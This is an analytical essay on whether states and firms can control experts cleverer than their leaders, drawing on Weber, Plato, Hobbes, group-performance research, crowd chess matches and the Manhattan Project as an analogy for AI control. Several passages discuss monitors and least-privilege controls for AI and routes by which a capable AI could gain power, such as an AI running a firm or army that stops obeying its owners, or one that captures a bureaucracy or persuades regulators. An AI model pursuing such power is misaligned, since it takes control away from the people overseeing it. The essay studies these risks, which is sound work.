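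Institutions usually control experts through their funding and jobs. A laboratory that loses its grant may close however clever its staff are, and an official who loses his post loses his income. The threat of dismissal works better on people who depend on their salaries. Weber argued that only officials with property could afford to risk their posts, so rulers gained power by recruiting people without any. Today an adviser with a secure university post has less to fear from a minister than a civil servant who lives on his salary does.

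Coercive power also makes the other two kinds of pooling more effective. A law can require a company to hand over its trial data, and a budget pays for inspectors and attracts replacements. In the consultant's case, the threat of losing future contracts reduced the number of inspections needed by about two thirds.

An institution is much less able to restrain an expert who already controls something it needs in order to punish him. Hanson considers an AI that runs a firm or an army and stops responding to its investors or government. They might cut off its outside supplies, but the AI could do a lot of damage before those ran out. Hanson is not greatly worried, because people have long experience of managers and officers who turn against the owners or governments they serve, and the usual safeguards mostly work. But as Armstrong said in reply to Hanson's earlier argument, such safeguards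 depend on institutions strong enough to enforce them.

### Where human power comes from

Besides how ministries work, the case for the institution draws on Grace's explanation that people are powerful mainly because they share their discoveries, save them up over generations and coordinate with each other. This explanation supports LeCun's opponents, although Grace's evidence that cleverness brings little power supports LeCun.

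Grace compares a Stone Age genius called Alice with an ordinary present-day American called Bob. Fetching water could take up most of Alice's day, whereas Bob can have drinks, furniture and electronics delivered from other continents. Most of what Bob has was produced by other people's intelligence, including that of everyone who lived between Alice and him. He also benefits from better coordination, since he has banks, instant messaging and the internet, whereas Alice's people might hold an occasional large meeting of several tribes.

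Grace thinks someone twice as clever as anybody else alive would get a larger share of the technology that anyone can buy, not technology twice as good as everybody else's, because each person adds almost nothing to the total. In Grace's view, anyone who expects one somewhat superhuman mind to outdo a society at inventing weapons is confusing one person with about a hundred thousand people.

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his quick mind, worked on it. Grace finds it plausible that the project would have taken twice as many person-years without certain people, but suspects that they were mostly the people running it.

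A rough calculation shows why one mind could make so little difference. If von Neumann did the work of a thousand ordinary employees, he added about 1 per cent to the project's labour, which would shorten a three-year project by eleven days. But work does not always add up this way, because a single idea can sometimes save years. The calculation also does not show how the army kept control of its physicists, which is a separate matter from how fast they worked.

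Grace recognises that having more people helps much less with one kind of task. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine, but none can solve a problem of difficulty ten. Then humanity as a whole cannot solve one either, and the first AI to do so surpasses all of humanity, though it is only slightly better than the best mathematician. Pooling abilities helps most when a task divides into parts, as building a bomb does, and less when success depends on one very hard step.

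Grace also guesses that AI systems will absorb humanity's stored knowledge and coordinate better than people. The account therefore strengthens the case that the state is more capable than one pharmacologist, but gives little reason to think humanity will be more capable than a large number of AI systems.

Hanson assumes that institutions are more capable than individuals. He writes that firms and governments "far more intelligent than individual humans" have taken over many roles in the last few centuries, and that people do not seem much worse off. He means this as reassurance about AI. In another post, *An Outside View of AI Control*, he says that large organisations involve waste and comfortable jobs for people who contribute little, but that people can still get what they want from them.

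The first half of Hanson's remark supports an objection to LeCun, since it makes the minister's state far more intelligent and powerful than her advisers. The second half counts against the objection, because it suggests that people live safely alongside things more intelligent than they are, and perhaps control them.

### Two older versions of the argument

The objection dates back at least to Plato's *Gorgias*, a dialogue from about 380 BC, in which an Athenian named Callicles complains that the weak make the laws. He says that the weak can frighten the strong into accepting equal shares because they are the majority, and that they tame the best men from childhood like young lions. He argues that the stronger should by nature rule the weaker, and that one day a man with enough force will break free and become master.

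Callicles tells Socrates that he means the same thing by "better", "superior" and "stronger". He readily agrees that the many, who make laws to restrain the exceptional man, are by nature superior to him. Socrates concludes that the laws of the many are the laws of the stronger, and that since most people believe equal shares are just, equality is just by nature as well as by convention. On this reasoning the exceptional man is the weaker party, and a defender of Hinton says much the same about the minister's adviser, who faces the state rather than one politician.

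Callicles protests that he did not mean a crowd of slaves whose only merit is physical strength. He now says that "superior" means wiser, and he agrees that one wise man is often superior to ten thousand fools. He then adds that the superior must understand public affairs and have the courage to carry out their plans. Socrates accuses him of changing his definition each time. The many are clearly stronger than the one, but nothing in the exchange shows that they are wiser. Socrates' reply therefore defeats only the first version of Callicles' claim.

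Just after the remark about ten thousand fools, Socrates describes a group that shares a store of food. One member, a doctor, is wiser about diet than the others but weaker than some of them. Socrates suggests that the doctor might be in charge of distributing the food, but would be punished if he took extra for himself. Plato thus puts an expert in charge of a task while the group can still punish him, which is roughly the position of a government scientist.

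More than two thousand years later, Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), based a theory of the state on a similar observation about force. He wrote that the weakest man is strong enough to kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others" who are in the same danger. He argued that anyone who plants or builds something desirable can expect other people to come with "forces united" and take it, and that nobody is secure until a common power keeps them all in awe. The book's frontispiece shows a king whose body is made up of his people's bodies.

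Hobbes believed that people differ so little in strength and quickness of mind that nobody is safe from a few others acting together. An argument about AI cannot rely on this premise, because people acting together might not succeed against something as far above them in ability as they are above frogs.

Hobbes also leaves out science, the ability that matters most in the minister's case. He argues that people are even more equal in mind than in body, because prudence comes from experience and equal time gives everyone an equal amount of it. But he sets science aside before making the comparison, calling it a skill that "very few have and but in few things". A pharmacologist has that kind of skill. Hobbes's argument therefore supports the claim that a state can overpower an expert, but not that it knows more than the expert does.

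### Whether the objection is true by definition

In the broad sense, capability includes coercive power. Controlling its experts is one of a state's aims, so success at this is evidence that the state is the more capable party. If the experts seized the government instead, an observer could conclude that they had been more capable all along. With this definition, no outcome would count against the rule that the more capable party controls the less capable, so the rule would be close to true by definition.

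The objector can avoid this by measuring capability beforehand. An observer could count each side's soldiers, money and staff, and predict that the side with more of them will be in control. This prediction can fail, as when a few officers overthrow a government that nominally commands a much larger army. But it is mainly a prediction about resources, and intelligence is only one of them. A state with enough of the others could control people or machines that reason better than anyone it employs.

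We also learn little about AI from the broad reading. A newly built system has no police, budget or legal authority, so in the broad sense a state is far more capable, and the rule implies that the state will control the system. If the system later acquires enough money, allies and weapons, the rule implies that it will control the state. The rule doesn't address whether the system could acquire these things, which is what people who worry about AI want to know.

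### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) distinguish capability from power, while the broad sense of capability includes both. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and argue that power, rather than intelligence, determines AI's effects on the world. People today are biologically very similar to their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor use "capability" in a sense close to the narrow one used here, and money, force and legal authority fall under power.

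Narayanan and Kapoor think loss of control would happen in two steps. AI systems would first turn growing capability into growing power, and that power would then lead to loss of control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They say that people who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about interrupting the first step and therefore concentrate on making sure that very powerful systems have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

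Many of their methods resemble those a ministry uses to control its experts. Auditors test a system before anyone uses it and at intervals afterwards, monitors watch for unexpected behaviour, and automatic circuit breakers stop the system when it crosses a safety threshold. Under the computer security principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task requires. A ministry does something similar when it gives its pharmacologists hospital statistics but no authority to sign regulations.

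Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. If they are right, institutions would become more capable along with the systems they control. This is plausible if the AI that helps an institution's inspectors is independent of the AI they inspect. If the two systems share the same aims, the inspectors are relying on the party they are supposed to check.

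The AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress than *AI as Normal Technology* does, replied to it at length in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply argues that changing the subject from intelligence to power obscures more than it clarifies. It cites a partly humorous paper which argues that no machine can be larger than a human, because size might mean height, weight or volume. A jumbo jet is still larger than a person, and the reply contends that an AI could be more intelligent than people in an equally plain way. This is a good answer to the complaint that intelligence is hard to define, but it doesn't remove the distinction between being intelligent and having power.

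Their more important reply is that capable systems can gain power over time. The AI Futures Project expects laboratories with superintelligent AI to use it to overcome obstacles that slow them down, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. People may also hand over influence to AI without anyone in authority deciding that they should, and least privilege offers little protection against this. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions, and a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In its view, the most aggressive users, rather than the most careful, determine how fast AI spreads.

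An AI might also have a reason to seek power. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for some of the same means, such as resources and staying in operation. Grace replies that this doesn't settle how much power a system would try to get. Ruling the world would make many human goals slightly easier to reach, but trying to rule it is so difficult and takes so many resources that it is almost never the best way to reach them. Whether the same would be true for an AI depends on how much easier the attempt would be for it. An AI's work also may not make it richer, since its owners may receive the payment.

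In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. That is correct, but some of these limits depend on people, who can change their minds. Cleverness cannot make a ten-year drug trial finish in a week, but a clever enough adviser might well persuade a regulator to accept a shorter trial.

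Weber gives a reason to take this route to power seriously. Once a bureaucracy exists, he wrote, it is "easily made to work for anybody" who can gain control of it. An enemy who occupies a country only has to change the top officials, and the rest go on working because everybody, including the enemy, needs them to. A party that starts without force can therefore try to win over or replace the few people who direct the state's force, instead of building up as much of its own. The millions whose labour and taxes produced that force would not prevent this, because whoever is in charge gets the use of what they contributed.

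People rarely turn greater ability into power. In the Swedish records, many men who scored better than the heads of large companies never rose above lower management, and most clever people never try to capture a state. Starting without force is therefore a serious handicap at human levels of ability, but there is no reason to think it would be permanent for a much more capable party with time to influence the people around it.

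### The institution's knowledge and reasoning

If force does not count, the state can be more capable than the pharmacologist only through knowledge and reasoning. It is easily more capable across many tasks, since it employs people who know about taxes, bridges and submarines, and he knows little about any of them. In pharmacology, whether it is more capable than he is depends on how well it uses what other pharmacologists know. The tsar's officials must have known a great deal between them, but little of that knowledge reached the tsar in a form he could use.

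Weber also thought that businessmen usually understand their own trades better than the officials who regulate them, because a firm's mistakes can lead to losses or even bankruptcy, while an official loses nothing by an error in his statistics. Firms can also hide their secrets more safely in their books than the authorities can in their files. He concluded that this alone keeps the authorities within narrow limits. States do tax and regulate firms that know more than they do, so inferior knowledge doesn't rule out control, but in Weber's account it weakens that control.

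Hanson's claim that firms are far more intelligent than individuals needs a similar qualification. A commenter under AI Impacts' survey notes that a company's share price often rises as soon as it dismisses its chief executive or abandons some other mistake that many investors had recognised for years. A much more intelligent party would not make errors that ordinary outsiders could see for so long. Another commenter replies that efficiency is relative, and that markets, which combine the judgement of many more people than a company does, may make some decisions better. A firm can do far more work, of far more kinds, than any individual and still make worse decisions than some of its employees would.

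Labour is easier to pool than judgement. Ten accountants can prepare about ten times as many tax returns as one, and nobody has to decide which of them is the best. If ten pharmacologists give ten different answers about the risks of cannabis, a ministry that picks one at random will do only as well, on average, as the average pharmacologist. To do as well as the best of them, it has to recognise the best answer or combine the answers in a way that removes their errors.

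## Whether a group is more capable than its best member

Capability here means only knowledge and reasoning. The psychologist Ivan Steiner argued in 1972 that a group's chances of outdoing its best member depend on the kind of task. The accountants' work and the pharmacologists' work differ in this way.

### Steiner's types of task

*Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) describes Steiner's three main types of group task. One is the *additive* task, such as pulling a weight or preparing tax returns, where the group's result is the sum of its members' results, so twice as many equally good members can do twice as much.

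In a *disjunctive* task, the group has to choose one answer, so it can do as well as its best member if it picks that member's answer. Suppose each pharmacologist independently has a 50 per cent chance of working out why a drug trial failed. The chance that at least one succeeds is 75 per cent with two people, 87.5 per cent with three and 99.9 per cent with ten, after which adding more people barely raises it.

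In a *conjunctive* task everybody has to succeed, so the weakest member limits the result. Climbers who share a rope can go no faster than the slowest of them. Keeping a secret is also conjunctive. If each official who knows about a planned drugs raid has a 99 per cent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that they all do is about 90 per cent for ten officials and 37 per cent for a hundred. A large institution is therefore worse at keeping secrets than almost any of its members, unless it limits how many people it tells.

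These rules describe what a group could achieve if its members worked together perfectly. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck use a simple formula for what it does achieve:

actual performance = potential − process losses + process gains.

A group can produce much less than its members would produce separately. People who pull a rope together each pull less than they would alone, mainly because they don't all pull at the same moment. Groups that brainstorm aloud usually produce fewer ideas than the same number of people who write separate lists, because only one person can speak at a time. Members may also put in less effort when nobody can tell who contributed what.

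### Throughput, delay and quality

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, borrows a distinction from computer networks between *throughput*, the amount of work a system completes in a given period, and *latency*, the time a single piece of work takes. A disk full of data takes days to arrive by post, but it can carry far more data per second than a dial-up internet connection, which starts to deliver immediately.

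An institution can complete more work than a single expert but take longer on each case. Suppose a licence application needs a day's work from each of five officials in turn. A ministry with fifty such officials can finish ten applications a day, but each application takes at least five days. One expert who understood the whole procedure might finish an application in three days, but could not match the ministry's output.

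Some work goes no faster when more people work on it, because each step needs the result of the step before. Miles's example is a simulation in which nobody can calculate the hundredth second until somebody has calculated the ninety-ninth. In most real work, only some steps have to happen in sequence. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, no number of people can finish it more than ten times as fast as one person.

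The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A *speed superintelligence* would do what a human mind does, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* would consist of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. A *quality superintelligence* would be at least as fast as a human mind and would think much better.

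AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, applies Bostrom's kinds of superintelligence to firms. Firms come closest to the collective kind, although Bostrom reserves the term for something far more powerful. A firm can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because each job can be split into parts that one person can handle. But no number of employees could program an operating system in a minute. Einstein invented general relativity, but according to the website, ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to do so.

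The Einstein thought experiment is a little unfair to institutions, because a university could have hired Einstein. Similarly, a state employs its best pharmacologist as well as its average ones, so it can match him on a question that only he can answer if it listens to him. To do better, it needs someone else who can improve on his answer.

### The best of many ideas

Miles built a simple model of a group that asks each member for an idea and keeps the best one. An average idea scores 100 and the standard deviation is 20, so about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. If the members are equally able and their ideas are independent, the best of *n* ideas will on average score

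100 + 20 × *m*(*n*),

where *m*(*n*) is the average highest value among *n* random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is about 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

Miles recognises that it is too generous to assume independence, because people who trained at the same universities tend to have the same good ideas and make the same mistakes. If members' ideas correlate at 0.5, half of the variance is common to everyone, and the group gains nothing from that half by choosing among its members. The other half has a standard deviation of 20 × √0.5, or about 14, which replaces the 20 in the formula.

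| Number of ideas | Average score of the best, if independent | Average score of the best, if correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 108 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 |

(Miles mentions lower averages from his own simulation, but they do not fit the standard deviation he gives.)

Increasing a group from one person to ten raises the score of its best idea by 31 points, while increasing it from a hundred to a thousand raises the score by 15. If an expert's ordinary ideas score 150, they are as good as the best idea from a hundred average colleagues when the colleagues' ideas are independent, or from about three thousand when those ideas correlate at 0.5. The best idea from seven billion people with independent ideas would score only about 228.

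The model also slightly overstates the advantage of groups, because it gives each person only one idea. An expert with enough time can have ten ideas and discard nine. His ideas would probably be more alike than ten people's, so he gains less from this than a group does, but part of a group's advantage is that it gets through the same number of ideas sooner.

### Recognising the best idea

The table assumes that the group can tell which idea is best, which Miles considers a second reason the model is too optimistic. He couldn't design a rocket, but if one explodes, he can tell that it needs more work. To judge the blueprints in advance, he would need nearly the same skills as the people who draw good ones.

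Miles's other example comes from the board game go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, and its thirty-seventh move in one game looked like a mistake to a commentator but turned out to be more or less the winning move. Miles argues that a company playing go would never have made it. An employee might have suggested it, but the people in charge would have turned it down.

Imperfect judgement reduces what a group gains from having many ideas. Suppose a minister's office scores a hundred independent ideas with random errors that have a standard deviation of 20, the same as that of the ideas. The idea it ranks first will be worth about 135 on average, rather than the 150 expected with perfect judgement. If the errors are twice as large, the average falls to 122, and if the office cannot judge the ideas at all, it falls to 100. If the errors have a standard deviation of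 20 and the ideas also correlate at 0.5, the hundred people yield about 120, the same as the average idea of a single expert who is only one standard deviation above the others.

When the answer is a number, an institution can average its experts' estimates instead of choosing between them. AI Impacts cites a 1924 experiment in which people estimated an object's weight. Group averages were more accurate than individual estimates, and larger groups did better, because random errors tend to cancel out. If ten pharmacologists each estimate how many people a drug will harm, with a typical error of 20 per cent, their average will have a typical error of about 6 per cent, provided the errors are independent. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the figure is about 15 per cent, and adding more pharmacologists cannot bring it below 14 per cent. An expert with a typical error of 5 per cent would be more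 accurate than the group average in both cases.

### Experiments with small groups

Groups most reliably beat their best members at logical puzzles whose answers anyone can check. In 2006 the psychologist Patrick Laughlin and three colleagues gave 760 students problems in which the letters A to J stood for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. The students worked alone or in groups of two to five. In each round they proposed a sum in letters, received the answer in letters and guessed what a letter stood for. They tried to break the code in as few rounds as possible.

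Groups of three or more needed fewer rounds than the best of an equal number of individuals, which is the right comparison because a group of three has three chances of including somebody clever. Pairs did not beat the better of two individuals. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that groups used more sophisticated equations, and that groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) also found that groups of three outperformed the best individuals at puzzles in which letters stand for digits in a sum.

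In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, an experiment in which people had to infer a hidden rule, groups of four were only as good at finding correct hypotheses as the second-best of four people who worked alone. But they avoided implausible hypotheses as well as the best of the four did. A 1932 experiment, which AI Impacts also summarises, fits this pattern. On the problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and usually somebody other than the proposer had rejected them. Colleagues seem to help more with rejecting wrong answers than with picking out the right one.

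Rank can make it harder for a group to recognise the right answer. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 study of three-man American aircrews, each with a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. Crews failed to adopt a correct solution in one case out of ten when the pilot had found it before the discussion, and in one case out of three when the gunner, who had the lowest status, had found it. A ministry that gives more weight to a senior adviser than to a junior one who is right will have the same trouble.

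*The Task Space* describes a much broader experiment, in which 1,231 people worked on 20 tasks, alone or in groups of three or six. Each task had an easy, a medium and a hard version. The researchers compared each group with three or six people who had worked alone. Groups did better than a random person from this comparison set on 19 of the 20 tasks, but better than the best person on only 5 tasks, and in 26 per cent of the combinations of task, difficulty and group size. Group performance ranged from three times worse than the best individual's to 60 per cent better.

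The best predictor of a group's advantage was whether the task had an answer that people could show to be correct. Groups did very well at unscrambling words and badly at moral dilemmas. Making words out of letters and writing advertisements both call for creativity, but groups beat their best members only at the first, perhaps because anyone can check whether a word exists, while people can disagree about whether an advertisement is appealing. Groups also gained more when they could divide up the work, and less when nobody could be sure that a solution would succeed.

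Making a task harder had no consistent effect on how groups compared with an average individual. It increased groups' lead in a puzzle about assigning students to rooms, but made them do relatively worse in a game of hitting moles as they popped up. In another task, people thought of ways to sort foods into categories, and groups produced on average 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. But three people who each matched the best individual without repeating each other's ideas would have produced three times as many as that individual.

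The participants were not specialists, and each task was short. A ministry's advisers have years of training and may have worked together for a long time, which could help them. In an experiment that AI Impacts cites, groups whose members had worked together before were better at detecting deception than newly formed groups. Earlier studies had found that new groups were no better at it than individuals. Detecting deception is especially important to an institution that has to control people who know more than its leader does.

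Other researchers have asked whether some groups are good at most kinds of task, just as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues tested 699 people in groups of two to five. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements, negotiated over limited resources and played draughts against a computer. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others, and a single factor explained more than 40 per cent of the variation in their scores. A group's score on this factor was only weakly related to the average intelligence of its members or to that of its cleverest member. It was more strongly related to how well the members read other people's emotions and how evenly they shared the conversation.

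In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the published data and argued that the evidence for a general factor in group performance was weak, and that a few groups that made little effort at any task could produce correlations like those reported. In 2021 Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. How members worked together predicted a group's score better than their individual skill did.

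The larger sample makes the factor more credible, although some of the researchers had originally proposed it. Even if the factor is real, it compares groups with each other, not with their own best members. The practical lesson for a ministry is only that hiring the cleverest pharmacologist in the country will not make its committee good at its job if the other members talk over him.

### Two chess champions against the world

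Chess games have tested this with far larger groups. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated player, beat a "World Team" that anyone with an internet connection could join. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, then also the highest-rated player, only drew with a similar team.

| | Kasparov, 1999 | Carlsen, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People on the team | More than 50,000 | More than 143,000 |
| Votes per move | About 5,000 | About 16,000 |
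| Official advisers | Four players aged 14 to 19 | Five coaches |
| How the team chose | The move with most votes | The move with most votes |
| Computer help | Open, on both sides | Against the site's rules, but hard to detect |
| Result | Kasparov won in 62 moves | Draw |

In the 1999 match, a few people did most of the World's thinking. Marko and Haworth (1999) estimate in *The Kasparov-World Match* that 90 to 95 per cent of voters saw only the moves that the official advisers recommended, while a core of 10 to 20 people regularly analysed the game on an internet forum. This arrangement worked well on the tenth move. Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old adviser, had discovered a new queen move. She recounts in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) that she presented it on the forum and wrote to another adviser about it, and the move narrowly won the vote. Kasparov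 called it "a great move, an important contribution to chess". Krush then collected other people's analysis, including Russian grandmasters', and the voters followed her recommendation on every move from the tenth to the fiftieth.

The World later lost a position that it could have drawn. On move 54 Étienne Bacrot, the highest-rated adviser, recommended a queen move that computer analysis later showed would have saved the game. Krush and others on the forum preferred to advance a pawn, and the voters sided with Krush, who had usually been right. Four moves later, an e-mail fault delayed Krush's recommendation, and the voters chose a move that the forum's analysts knew would lose quickly. Many players blamed the defeat on this, but Kasparov already had a winning position.

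Some people claimed to have rigged the vote on move 51 by voting many times. Microsoft, which ran the match, denied that this was possible until one player, Martin Sims, showed that he could cast 5 per cent of the votes for a move by himself.

Both sides used computers. Members of the World Team ran chess programs and used computer tables of endings with few pieces, although the programs of the time gave poor advice in the final queen ending. Kasparov used a program called Deep Junior and read his opponents' forum during the game. He also consulted two other strong players, so the contest was between a very large group and a very small one led by a champion.

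The game against Carlsen began from a shuffled arrangement of the pieces, so neither side could rely on memorised openings. TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, reports 508,000 votes and more than 30,000 forum comments in six weeks. The World nearly ruined its position on the fifth move, when 35 per cent of voters chose a bishop move that would have lost a piece. According to *Magnus Vs. The World Update* (2025), the bishop move led the voting until "a massive team discussion effort" changed enough minds. The move lost by 700 votes. As in the laboratory, the group was good at rejecting a mistake once somebody had pointed it out. Carlsen said that after he gained a slight advantage in the opening, "they didn't give me a single chance". LatestLY (2025) reports that Chess.com, which organised the game, had predicted he would win by a wide margin.

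By 2025 anyone could run a free program that played far better than Carlsen. Chess.com's general rules forbid players to consult such programs during a game, but nobody could watch 143,000 people. A few cheaters who argued well on the forum could have improved the World's play. The narrow escape on move five suggests that most voters were not using a program, but it doesn't show how much any cheaters helped.

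The draw is therefore weak evidence that crowds have become better at pooling their judgement. Crowds have also done poorly in similar matches. Anatoly Karpov easily beat a crowd of internet voters in 1996. Carlsen drew with the readers of a Norwegian newspaper in 2002, when he was eleven, and beat a team of his fellow Norwegians in 2014. In 2024 the former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat around 70,000 people in 29 days, as Paul recounts in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*.

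All these matches set a group against an outsider, so they do not show whether the group played better than its best member would have alone. Alexander Khalifman, one of the grandmasters who helped Krush, took a break from the game in 1999 to play in a world championship in Las Vegas, which he won. The World certainly played much better than its average voter, but it is unclear whether it played better than Khalifman would have on his own.

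### Where an institution outdoes its best expert

A ministry easily outdoes its best pharmacologist on work that spans many fields or where people's contributions add up, but within pharmacology its advantage depends on the question. Chemists trying to identify an unknown drug can test each other's suggestions, so as a group they may well do better than the best of them would alone. The question of whether cannabis will cause more psychosis in twenty years is more like the moral dilemmas and advertisements, because nobody can demonstrate the answer in time. On such questions the ministry will probably do no better than its best expert, and it may do worse if his colleagues outvote or outrank him. It will also be slower than he is in an emergency, and a new theory of addiction is more likely to come from one exceptional person than from a committee of average ones.

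To control an adviser, though, a ministry only has to recognise when his advice is wrong, and groups seem to be better at rejecting errors than at finding the truth. This makes the case for institutions stronger than a comparison of who has the best ideas would suggest. The go example shows the limit of this argument. If an adviser is so far ahead that his best advice looks wrong to everybody else, his colleagues may reject it, and they may be equally unable to recognise bad advice that looks sound.

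In that situation the ministry can still match its best expert by adopting whatever he recommends, but only as long as he stays and tells the truth.

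## What an institution can do without the experts it controls

A ministry that matches its best expert by following his advice is using his ability, and it can do so only while he cooperates. This is a problem for anyone who defends Hinton by saying that a state is more capable than the experts it directs. Much of a state's capability in physics, in the narrow sense, consists of its physicists. Anyone who asks whether the state controls its physicists, and also counts their ability as part of the state's, is counting them twice.

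If an institution's capabilities include those of the experts it controls, it can never be less capable than they are, because it can in principle do whatever they can. Suppose a state's capability in physics could be scored at 100, with physicists supplying 95 and everybody else 5. The state would beat the physicists by 100 to 95, and it would still beat them if everybody else supplied almost nothing. A fair test compares the experts with the *remainder*, meaning what the institution can still do without the experts it is supposed to control. In this example, that means comparing the physicists' 95 with a remainder of 5.

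What a state can do without the experts it is trying to control depends on who they are. If it has 100 physicists and is trying to control one, it may still have the other 99. If it is trying to control the whole profession, it has only its laboratories, its records and the money to train or hire replacements, which takes years. Physicists add to a state's capability in a war with another state, but in a dispute about whether one of them is telling the truth, a colleague adds to it only if she would report him. If the physicists act together, the state has only its laboratories, records and money, even if it set out to control just one of them.

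### Amateurs and trained officials

Weber compared a political master to a dilettante facing experts. He observed in *Bureaucracy* that modern office work usually requires thorough training and takes up an official's full working capacity, whereas a minister may serve only from one election to the next. He added that officials protect their advantage by keeping their knowledge secret, and he considered the official secret bureaucracy's own invention. Without her officials, the minister has a few personal aides and the right to sign or refuse what her department submits.

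The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, start from Weber's remark that officials own none of the equipment of government but may have substantial control over it. They distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's directors, but the top executives may dominate the directors and in turn approve whatever its divisions propose.

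"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" models a principal and an agent who choose among projects that look alike until somebody investigates them. At least one project is so bad that a person who knew nothing would rather do nothing than pick at random. With probability *E* the principal learns what every project is worth, and with probability *e* the agent does. If the principal is informed, she chooses the project she likes best, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent is informed, she approves his proposal, because on average it is better for her than doing nothing. He then has real authority, although she keeps formal authority.

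Suppose a minister knows enough to decide in 20 per cent of cases and her officials, independently, in 80 per cent. She decides 20 per cent of cases on her own knowledge. In another 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8), she knows too little and approves the officials' choice. In the remaining 16 per cent (0.8 × 0.2), nobody knows enough and nothing happens. The officials therefore make about three-quarters of the decisions she signs (64 out of every 84).

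The harm this does her depends on how closely their aims match hers. Let *B* be the value to her of the project she would choose if she were informed, and let *α* be the fraction of that value she gets, on average, from the officials' favourite. Leaving out what it costs her to inform herself, she can expect

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*.

If *B* is 100 and *α* is 0.5, she gets 20 from her own decisions and 32 from the officials' decisions, or 52 in total. Without their knowledge she would get only 20, which is the value of the remainder in this example.

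She might try to do better by learning more, but officials who expect her to overrule them have less reason to investigate. Suppose that when she doubles the share of cases she is informed about to 40 per cent, the officials' share falls to 60 per cent.

| | She knows in 20%, they know in 80% | She knows in 40%, they know in 60% |
|---|---|---|
| She decides on her own knowledge | 20% | 40% |
| She approves their choice | 64% | 36% |
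| Nobody knows enough | 16% | 24% |
| Her expected gain if *α* = 0.5 | 52 | 58 |
| Her expected gain if *α* = 0.9 | 77.6 | 72.4 |

Closer supervision helps her when the officials' aims differ a lot from hers, but does more harm than good when they nearly agree with her.

The model also suggests why officials keep secrets. If they help the minister become informed, she will choose her favourite project. If they don't, and she remains uninformed, they get their own favourite in 80 per cent of cases. They gain from helping her only if her favourite is worth more than 80 per cent as much to them as their own, so even officials who agree with her about most things may prefer her to stay uninformed.

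In the basic model, the minister can safely approve what she doesn't understand, because the officials' favourite project never harms her. Aghion and Tirole also consider a case in which one of the serious candidates would harm her. An uninformed minister can then refuse to approve any proposal until the officials show her, with evidence she can verify, that it is not the harmful one. So formal authority has some value even for people who lack the experts' knowledge, if they can insist on evidence and somebody on their side can check it. Army officers, bankers and aviation regulators have all had the right to refuse people who knew more than they did, with very different results.

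### The Manhattan Project and Oppenheimer

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project from September 1942, could not judge its physics. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), he recalled asking scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate the amount of material a bomb would need. They said they might be wrong by a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who has to prepare for between ten and a thousand guests.

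Groves and his officers could still check a good deal themselves. They could see whether the factories were going up, how much uranium and plutonium came out of them, and, in July 1945, that the test bomb exploded. Groves relied on other scientists to check the physics. Richard Tolman and James Conant advised him, and a committee under the chemical engineer Warren Lewis reviewed the work. So even without the experts at any one laboratory, the government still had some very good scientists.

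Groves controlled the project mainly by dividing information. Each person was supposed to know what his own job required and nothing else, and most of the workforce did not know that they were helping to build a bomb. This made leaks less likely and kept most people from arguing about what the bomb was for. But the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that engineers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were planning to handle the material in ways that could have caused a nuclear accident, because nobody had told them enough physics to see the danger. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos where scientists designed the bomb, persuaded Groves to let them discuss the work with each other fairly freely.

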